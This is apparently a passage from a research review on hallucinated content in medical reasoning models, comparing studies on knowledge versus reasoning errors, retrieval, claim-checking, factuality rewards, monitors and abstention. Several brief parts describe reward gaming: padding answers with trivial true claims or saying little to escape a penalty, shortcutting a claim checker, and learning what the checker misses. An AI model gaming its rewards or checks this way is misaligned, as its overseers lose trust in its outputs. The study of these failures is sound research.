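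The paper also reports that skill in mathematical reasoning transfers poorly to medicine. The researchers gave the same medical training to a 7B Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, which they describe as focused on mathematics and code. After SFT, it averaged 38.07% on five medical benchmarks, while the general model averaged 52.79%. Adding RL lowered its score to 31.48% but raised the general model's to 60.02%.

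The paper attributes the gap largely to missing medical knowledge, which is plausible. But DeepSeek built the distilled model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, so the two models differed before either was trained to write long traces. In the paper's example of the distilled model's failures, every medical statement in the trace is correct, but the model chose fluorometholone, a steroid eye drop, without considering ketotifen, which has fewer side effects.

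### Four models behind a correlation of 0.998

The paper's most striking figure is a correlation of 0.998 between average Knowledge Index and average accuracy, about 0.3 higher than the correlation for Information Gain. It appears to come from only four models:

| Model | Accuracy | Knowledge Index | Information Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, SFT | 38.07% | 56.49 | 2.249 |
| Distilled, SFT and RL | 31.48% | 54.29 | 2.309 |
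| General, SFT | 52.79% | 63.40 | 2.347 |
| General, SFT and RL | 60.02% | 64.23 | 2.348 |

The correlation between accuracy and Knowledge Index in this table is 0.987. It reaches 0.998 only if the last model's accuracy is 54.06%, as the paper's text states. That model's individual benchmark scores average 60.02%, so the table is at least internally consistent.

The difference between 0.987 and 0.998 matters less than the fact that there are only four models. They form two pairs, and the general pair scores higher on both accuracy and knowledge, so almost anything the general models do better would also correlate strongly with accuracy. A correlation across models also can't show what went wrong on individual questions. In the paper, knowledge correlates with accuracy far more strongly than reasoning does on PubMedQA (0.897 versus 0.465), which is strange because that benchmark supplies the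 evidence.

Other figures are also inconsistent. The average increase in Knowledge Index from SFT is 6.2% in the introduction but 13.69 points in the results. Adding RL after SFT raised the index by 2.2 points according to the text, but by 0.8 according to the table. The general model's Information Gain after SFT is 2.347 in the table but 0.22 in the comparison of training methods, and 0.22 matches the average of only three of the five benchmarks. These discrepancies don't change the direction of most results, but they make the exact sizes unreliable.

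### Audits that blame reasoning

Kim and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in the November 2025 revision of their paper. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than to gaps in knowledge. General-purpose models also did better than medically specialised ones. The median share of responses free of hallucination was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for specialised models. If medical knowledge were the main limit, one might expect the specialised models to do better.

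But the general models may also have had more medical knowledge. The specialised models in the paper's first version included MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, each with 13 billion parameters and built on older Llama models. Kim and colleagues compared them with systems such as o1-preview and Gemini 2.0, which are newer and probably much larger. A fairer test of medical training compares a model with the one it started from, and m1 did better than the Qwen models it was built on.

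The physicians' attributions are also uncertain. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026), a review of the field, lists the small sample and the moderate agreement between annotators among the study's limitations. For example, the three physicians who commented on GPT-4o's timeline for the man with weak legs each used a different label: "condition unsupported", "time unsupported" and, for leaving out his gastric bypass, "other unsupported". That omission could be due to poor reasoning or careless reading, but it doesn't show that the model lacked any medical fact.

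Two studies of more practical tasks also found few knowledge errors. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) examined 178 failures in reviews of 148 patients' medicines. Only 25 (14%) were factual, a category that included hallucinations, gaps in drug knowledge and misapplied guidelines. The other 153 comprised:

- 51 cases of overconfidence leading to premature action
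- 49 failures to adapt a protocol to the patient
- 30 misunderstandings of how healthcare is delivered
- 23 unsafe sequences of interventions

The 30 failures involving how the health service works are arguably gaps in knowledge too, but counting them as factual would raise the factual share to only 31%.

*LiveMedBench* (2026) attributes 0–8% of leading models' worst failures to gaps in knowledge and 35–48% to neglect of the patient's context. A language model assigned these causes, and its instructions may have influenced the result because their example of a root cause was a model that recognised the disease but ignored the patient's pregnancy. However, the instructions also included "Knowledge Deficit" as a sample label.

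### Why the two sides can both be right

The tasks allow different errors. A question about where an artery comes from gives a model little chance to confuse the order of events. In Kim and colleagues' case reports, much of the necessary information was in the text, and one of the three tasks was about time.

Suppose a model gets 20% of recall questions wrong because it lacks the facts, and 20% of timeline questions wrong because it confuses the order of events. On a test with 90 recall questions and 10 timeline questions, it makes 18 knowledge errors and 2 reasoning errors, so missing knowledge accounts for 90% of its errors. If the same model takes a test with 10 recall questions and 90 timeline questions, missing knowledge accounts for only 10%.

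Missing knowledge and faulty reasoning can also occur in the same answer. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022), an early study of step-by-step medical answers, a medical expert annotated 50 reasoning traces. Of the 34 that led to wrong answers, 86% contained reasoning errors and 74% showed incorrect or insufficient knowledge. At least 60% therefore had both problems, and a study that assigns one cause to each wrong answer could put these under either.

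Reviewers also differ on what counts as a reasoning error. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that limited medical knowledge was the main bottleneck, based on a review of 75 explanations that eleven doctors helped conduct. It says the most noticeable inconsistencies came from difficulty in integrating clinical information "rather than from flawed reasoning per se". Other reviewers might well call that difficulty a reasoning error. The study also used small models, with around 8 billion parameters, which probably have larger gaps in their knowledge than leading commercial models.

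Models also fail in different ways on the same cases. *CLExEval* (2026) tested models on 40 cases, each with five levels of missing information, and checked whether the correct diagnosis appeared in the reasoning trace when a model answered incorrectly. HuatuoGPT never mentioned the correct diagnosis in 56% of its failures, and considered but dropped it in the other 44%. GPT-4o-mini considered but dropped it in 68.6% of its failures.

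These shares are not exact measures of missing knowledge. A model may have learned a lot about a disease and still fail to name it, especially after the researchers have removed the clues that point to it. It may also include the right disease in a long list with no good basis for choosing it over the others.

A training experiment suggests that facts alone are not enough, even when most errors are knowledge errors. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) compared models trained on textbook-style material with models trained on clinical cases. Knowledge errors were the majority in every version. But reasoning errors made up a larger share after textbook-style training than in the base model, which the paper interprets as a gap between knowing a fact and applying it. Training on cases reduced both the total number of errors and the share due to knowledge. Applying facts to patients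 may therefore have made the facts easier to recall.

### Sorting exam questions into knowledge and reasoning

Researchers can sort a benchmark's questions into those that need recall and those that need reasoning, then compare the scores. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for 11 benchmarks in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*. They trained a classifier on MedXpertQA, which labels each question as mainly testing knowledge or reasoning. On a 100-question test set, the classifier matched 81% of the original labels and a medical expert matched 79%.

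Only 32.8% of the questions across the benchmarks were reasoning-heavy. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) suggests something similar from a smaller check, in which four medical students rated 180 questions on a five-level scale. Most questions in the general-purpose benchmarks needed only direct recall or a single deduction. This helps explain why exam studies find so many knowledge errors, and perhaps why long reasoning often adds little.

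But models scored lower on the reasoning questions than on the knowledge questions. Thapa and colleagues retrained HuatuoGPT-o1, and their version got 56.9% of the knowledge questions and 44.8% of the reasoning questions right. They see this gap as evidence that reasoning is the more basic weakness.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the gap alone, because a reasoning question can require several facts. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of knowing any given fact and never makes a logical mistake. It will answer 80% of one-fact questions from knowledge, but only 51% of questions that require three independent facts. The gap would come entirely from missing knowledge. The questions also differ in length, and a simple program using only word count could match the labels 72% of the time.

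*MediQAl* (2025), a French benchmark, uses a prompt that requires labeling each question as either "Understanding" or "Reasoning". These labels have the same limitation, because they can't show that a question requires both.

Another of Thapa and colleagues' experiments is more informative because it leaves the model's stored facts unchanged. They began the model's reply with a sentence that proposed a wrong option, expressed uncertainty and promised more thought, then let the model continue. The score of MedReason, a medical reasoning model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%. Its weights were the same in both runs, so it must have had enough knowledge to answer many of the questions it now got wrong. Scores fell less for larger general models and those trained with RL, and more on reasoning-heavy questions.

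*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tests models on clinical tasks, such as attributing causes and assessing risks, and separately asks direct questions about the knowledge each task requires. Models averaged 0.918 on the knowledge questions but only 0.25 on the tasks. Missing facts can't easily explain so large a difference. However, a model may recognise a fact in a direct question more easily than it recalls that fact while working on a case, so some of the failures may be failures of recall.

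### Supplying the missing fact

A more decisive test is to give the model the fact it supposedly lacks and ask the question again. For the artery question, this would mean adding one line about the artery's origin while keeping the model and thinking budget the same. If the error disappears, the model either lacked the fact or couldn't recall it. If the error remains, it must have another cause. The added line shouldn't give away the answer, because even a model that reasons badly could then copy it.

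Two recent medical studies come close to this test. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) asked seven models about cancer drugs for patients whose tumours had particular mutations. Some mutations make a tumour resistant to a drug, so a doctor shouldn't recommend it. The researchers then asked the same questions again, adding only a statement of the relevant evidence to the prompt.

All seven models improved, so a lack of accessible knowledge had caused some of the errors. Six of the seven also endorsed suitable drugs more often, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the improvement. With the contradicting evidence in the prompt, the models still endorsed the drug in 6.1–23.1% of the resistance cases. Most of these endorsements were hedged suggestions to consider the drug, and the models recommended it outright in only 0.3–3.5% of all resistance cases.

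The paper describes the added evidence as close to an answer key, so the improvement is an upper estimate of how much the knowledge alone could help. The remaining errors are more informative, because a missing fact can't explain them.

*When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested models on questions about unusual patients whom standard guidelines don't cover. Models did better with access to relevant case reports, but still made many errors when given the exact report that contained the answer. For leading models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, more than 40% of those errors came from doing a different task from the one requested, such as listing several treatments instead of giving one action. Some of these answers may be medically reasonable, so the count probably overstates how often the models misunderstood the case.

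Results from other tasks are also mixed. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), supplying the correct evidence sharply improved models' judgments of biomedical claims. But *MedCoG* (2026), which tested a system that decides when to add outside knowledge, found less benefit on a set of hard MedQA questions. Extra knowledge would have helped with only 13 of them, while the model's own reasoning would have been enough for 33 others. Another 33 remained unsolved under every strategy tested, and some may have needed facts that no strategy supplied.

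The test has a weakness with small models, which may not use a fact even when it is in the prompt. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave models passages containing the answers to general-knowledge questions. With these passages, a 7B model gave exactly the right answer to only 14.6% of the questions it couldn't answer unaided, or about 21% after allowing for differences in format. In most of its failures, the reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage. The smaller m1 models also have 7B parameters, so if one still missed the artery question with the fact in its prompt, it might have failed to use the added line.

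## What reduces invented content while keeping the benefit of reasoning?

Rewarding a model for true claims as well as good answers has the best evidence so far for reducing invented content while keeping the benefit of reasoning. In one medical model, this training roughly halved the share of false claims and lowered the score on a health benchmark by about one point. Looking up medical texts raises accuracy, and some models can reason much more briefly without becoming less accurate, but the main tests of both methods counted right answers rather than invented details. Training a model to decline questions greatly reduces wrong answers but also eliminates many right ones.

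No single remedy covers every kind of confabulation. Yu and colleagues point out that the same wrong answer can come from an unsupported premise, an invalid inference or an earlier error that the model reuses, and that these need different fixes.

### Using the model's reasoning to search

Retrieval gives a model relevant documents before it answers, so it isn't relying only on what it learned in training. The usual method searches with the words of the question, which often don't include the concept the model needs. *RAR²* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a patient who is weak in the upper body and arms and won't move the legs. The useful documents are about infant botulism, which the question never names.

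RAR² therefore has the model reason about what knowledge the question may involve, then uses that reasoning as the search query. A keyword search returns 32 passages from 30.4 million documents, including research papers, textbooks and Wikipedia. The model then reasons again with the passages in its prompt. In a preliminary test with Qwen2.5-7B, searching with the reasoning scored 4.8 points higher on average than searching with the question. Searching with the question left accuracy unchanged or lower on most test sets.

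The researchers also trained the model on pairs of better and worse examples of both the reasoning it used to search and its final answers.

| | MedQA | MedXpertQA | Average of six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no retrieval | 57.8% | 13.3% | 47.2% |
| RAR² without training | 64.9% | 17.6% | 54.3% |
| RAR² with training | 76.4% | 21.0% | 60.5% |

Training probably helped most on MedQA because the training questions came from it. The comparison did not include the trained model without retrieval, so part of the second gain may come from better answering rather than better searching.

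More reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. In the parallel version, the model wrote up to eight separate lines of reasoning, which the researchers joined into one query. The Yonsei study's parallel scaling instead chose an answer from among the samples. In the iterative version, the model read the retrieved documents before reasoning and searching again. Accuracy generally rose with both methods, but iteration gained at most about two points, or roughly 25 of MedQA's 1,273 questions and 6 of MedBullets' 308.

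None of these tests counted invented details, and the training didn't directly discourage them. It treated reasoning as good if it led to the right answer both directly and after retrieval, so reasoning that contained a false statement could still qualify. An invented finding could also distort the search. In the gout vignette, a query containing the invented uric acid value would favour passages about high uric acid, which would then seem to confirm the diagnosis.

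### Similar cases and self-criticism

In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) retrieved worked examples instead of medical facts. BioMistral-7B got 348 of 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries wrong, and the researchers stored its mistakes with the correct answers. For each new question, they found the stored patient with the most similar discharge summary and showed the tested model a good answer about that patient, a mistake with its correction, or both.

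They also tried self-critique. The model answers, then looks for its most significant error. If it finds none, it keeps the answer. Otherwise it rewrites the answer with a retrieved example as a guide, compares the two versions and can still return to the original. GPT-4o judged the results:

| Model | Question only | With similar examples | With self-critique and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 53.8% | 48.4–52.2% | 50.8% |
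| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 76.9% | 74.7–75.9% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 86.9–88.6% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% | 92.0–93.1% | 93.4% |

Adding similar examples rarely helped and often lowered accuracy slightly. This makes sense because another patient's record contains no information about this patient, and the discharge summary already contains the evidence. RAR² helped on exam questions, where the model may lack the fact needed to answer.

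The uncorrected figures are safer to use than Liao and colleagues' headline figures, which correct for the judge's errors with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The paper reports that self-critique raised the DeepSeek model from 76.9% to 85.9%, but applying the estimator to the measured 81.9% gives about 83%. For BioMistral, the paper reports a gain of 2.3 points, while the uncorrected scores show a loss of 3.

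Self-critique makes the model think more, as inserting "Wait" does, but it tells the model to look for a specific error and lets it keep its first answer. This may be why self-critique helped most of these models while inserting "Wait" did little for m1, although the tasks and models also differ. Self-critique took two to four times as long per question. The experiment didn't test it without a retrieved example, so we can't tell whether the documented errors helped. Qwen3-8B did better when asked to answer first and explain afterwards, reaching 94.3%, than it did with the whole procedure.

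### Checking an answer claim by claim

Another approach is to search for evidence after the model has answered. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with retrieved guideline passages, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that failed this check. The researchers ran every question three times with each of four search set-ups, which gave 1,920 final answers.

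They then audited all 606 claims that the checker had rejected on its first pass and found that only 284 (47%) were real errors. Another 235 were correct, and the rest followed other sources or other versions of the guidelines. These false alarms do harm because a model that has to rewrite a correct claim may make it wrong. The corrections had introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the checker still flagged in final answers.

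Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in only 1.7% of final answers, but this excludes errors the checker accepted. A physician who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. The checker accepted about seven claims per answer, so if errors are independent, roughly one answer in five contains at least one, though the uncertainty is large (about 5% to 40%). The five errors were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

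The checker also exempted claims about the individual patient, so an invented blood result would pass. The procedure costs under two US cents per answer. Running it three times caught 71–80% of the known errors, compared with 36–41% for a single run.

### Why a reward for the answer misses a false step

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards only the final answer. Suppose a model writes two traces for the gout vignette, one with the invented uric acid value and one without, and both choose B. Both earn the same reward, so training has no reason to prefer the honest one. In general, if *r*(*A*) is the reward for answer *A*, two models that give the same answers equally often earn the same average reward, whatever they write in their traces. Adding a term that depends on the trace *T* separates them:

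total reward = *r*(*A*) + λ × *r*(*T*),

where λ sets how much the trace counts.

Rewarding correct answers can still reduce false reasoning steps indirectly, when those steps lead to wrong answers. This may be why reinforcement learning raised the Knowledge Index in the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, tested the difference in chemistry, where a program can check many claims exactly. If a trace mentions a carboxylic acid, the program looks for that group in the molecule. The researchers counted a claim as fabricated if the group appeared neither in the question, nor in the model's answer, nor in the reference answer where one existed. They followed one model through its training:

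| Stage | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Original model | 34.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning on chemical reasoning | 22.1% |
| After RL that rewarded only the answer | 22.6% |
| After RL that rewarded a correct answer only if the trace had no fabricated claim | 4.3% |

The model kept its task performance and wrote traces of about the same length, so the improvement didn't come from saying less.

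This result may have come partly from a shortcut. A claim passes if it matches the model's own answer, so later claims pass more easily when the model settles on an answer early. After the new training, the model wrote its complete answer inside the trace more often (22% of traces, up from 14%).

After the new training, the traces contained fewer false claims, but their claims apparently influenced the answers even less than before. In traces that contained a drafted structure, replacing the named groups with wrong ones changed 5.7% of correct answers before the training and 1.8% after it.

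### Rewards for true medical claims

Medical claims are harder to check than claims about a molecule, which a program can compare with the molecule itself. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a 235-billion-parameter medical model whose developers used a search system to check claims. The system splits each response into separate claims, looks for evidence in sources such as clinical guidelines, and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

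A model can reduce a simple penalty on its share of false claims by adding trivial true ones. If 2 of a response's 10 claims are false, adding ten true claims cuts the share from 20% to 10%. A model can also avoid the penalty by saying very little. The developers therefore merged claims that meant the same thing and gave more weight to those central to the response. They also applied almost no penalty to responses with a task score below 0.75 and the full penalty only above about 0.95, so that the model would first learn to answer well and then learn to be cautious.

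| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factual reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 with it | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 at high effort | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Even at the lower rate, a long response with 30 independent claims has a 52% chance of containing at least one refuted claim, down from 76%.

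The evaluation used a stricter version of the same checking system that supplied the reward, so the model may partly have learned what that system misses. The developers conclude that the remaining false claims are predominantly "honest errors", in which the model states a false belief it holds. However, in their test only 44.9% of the refuted claims fully matched the model's internal belief, though this was a higher share than before the training.

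Like other checks against reference texts, this reward does little to prevent invented patient findings. *Clinical-R1* (2025) addresses them more directly. Its model first lists facts from the case, and the reward requires the conclusion to cite them. The paper reports that this made answers more faithful to the case than standard RL did and discouraged invented laboratory values and disease stages. The model can still misinterpret a finding that it cites correctly.

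Other methods score the reasoning in more detail. *MedCEG* (2025) compares it with a map of the critical evidence, and *FaithMed* (2026) judges each step against criteria from evidence-based medicine. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) criticises several earlier methods for merging the step scores into a single reward for the whole trace, which doesn't directly correct the step that went wrong.

### Catching a false step as it appears

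A monitor could stop a trace before a false step affects the rest. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained two small classifiers on a model's internal activations after each sentence. One estimates whether the new sentence contains false or unsupported content. The other estimates whether such content has taken over the reasoning so far, which can remain true even when the latest sentence is correct. The researchers used more than 10,000 traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answering general rather than medical questions. Claude 4.5 labelled the sentences, and people checked a sample.

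The paper claims over 87% accuracy for both classifiers, but in its results for single sentences, accuracy is 80% for the Llama model, 79% for Qwen and 93% for DeepSeek. Even the 93% is only about 7 points better than a monitor that never flagged a sentence, which would be right about 86% of the time because only about 14% of the DeepSeek model's sentences were false.

A bigger problem is that the sentence classifier misses many early errors, which are the most useful ones to correct. In the Llama model's traces, it caught only about a third of the false sentences in the first third of a trace, but over 80% in the last third. About a quarter of its alarms were false. It also needs access to the model's activations, which users of commercial models don't have.

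Many other detectors can't intervene at a particular step because they give a whole trace a single score, as *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) points out. A detector may also perform well without assessing the reasoning. To test for this, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes altering a trace while leaving its reasoning intact. If the detector then fails, it was relying on something other than the reasoning. For medicine, *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate model to look up evidence and judge whether a given trace contains errors.

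### Shorter traces for easier questions

Skipping a long reasoning trace when a question doesn't need one removes places where false content could appear. *AdaThink-Med* (Rui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models to adjust the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the question. During training, the model answers each question several times, and the question counts as easy if most answers are right and the model is confident in them. On easy questions, shorter correct answers earn more reward. On hard questions, longer wrong attempts earn more than shorter wrong ones, which encourages the model to explore.

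Across six medical benchmarks, the Qwen2.5-7B version cut its average output from 497 tokens to 106 and gained 0.25 points of accuracy. The Llama-3.1-8B version went from 410 tokens to 64 and lost 1.13 points. The models wrote more on GPQA's hard science questions than on MedQA.

In pilot runs, two methods that rewarded brevity alone failed. The models learned to answer with almost no reasoning, and their accuracy dropped sharply. In tests without answer options, they stopped producing meaningful answers.

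Rui and colleagues measured accuracy and length but did not count false statements. A 64-token trace can hold fewer invented claims than a 410-token one, but a model that has wrongly learned that thiazides lower uric acid may still use that error in its answer without writing it down. The original traces were also short, so these results don't show what would happen with a model that normally writes several thousand tokens.

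### Rewarding "I don't know"

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, changed the reward so that guessing no longer always pays. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average. It should therefore answer only when

*p* > λ / (1 + λ).

With a penalty of 1, the model needs to be more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 5, more than 83%.

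They trained separate versions of Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, each with a different penalty. These are the results on questions the models hadn't seen:

| Penalty λ | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.0% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% | 87.0% |

With a penalty of 5, the model was usually right when it answered, but it answered only 7% of the questions. With a penalty of 10, it declined almost everything. The results were similar on MedQA, where a penalty of 5 raised accuracy on answered questions from 52.5% to 85.7% but left 94% unanswered. A larger model with more medical knowledge would presumably decline less often.

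The model was only slightly better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. On the questions that the version with a penalty of 1 usually declined, the version with no penalty was right 37.6% of the time, compared with 50.1% overall. Passing declined questions to a less cautious model could recover some of those right answers. Mohamadi and colleagues found that this worked on logic puzzles and mathematics.

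Merely telling models that they would lose points for wrong answers had little effect. Eleven leading models usually declined less than 1% of questions on MedQA and two other test sets, even when the penalty was 100 points. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a simple instruction made two models decline most questions, but those questions had no answer options, whereas multiple-choice questions always include a plausible one.

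The reward also doesn't depend on whether the reasoning trace is accurate. In the gout vignette, a model that chose B would earn the full point even if its reasoning included the invented uric acid value.
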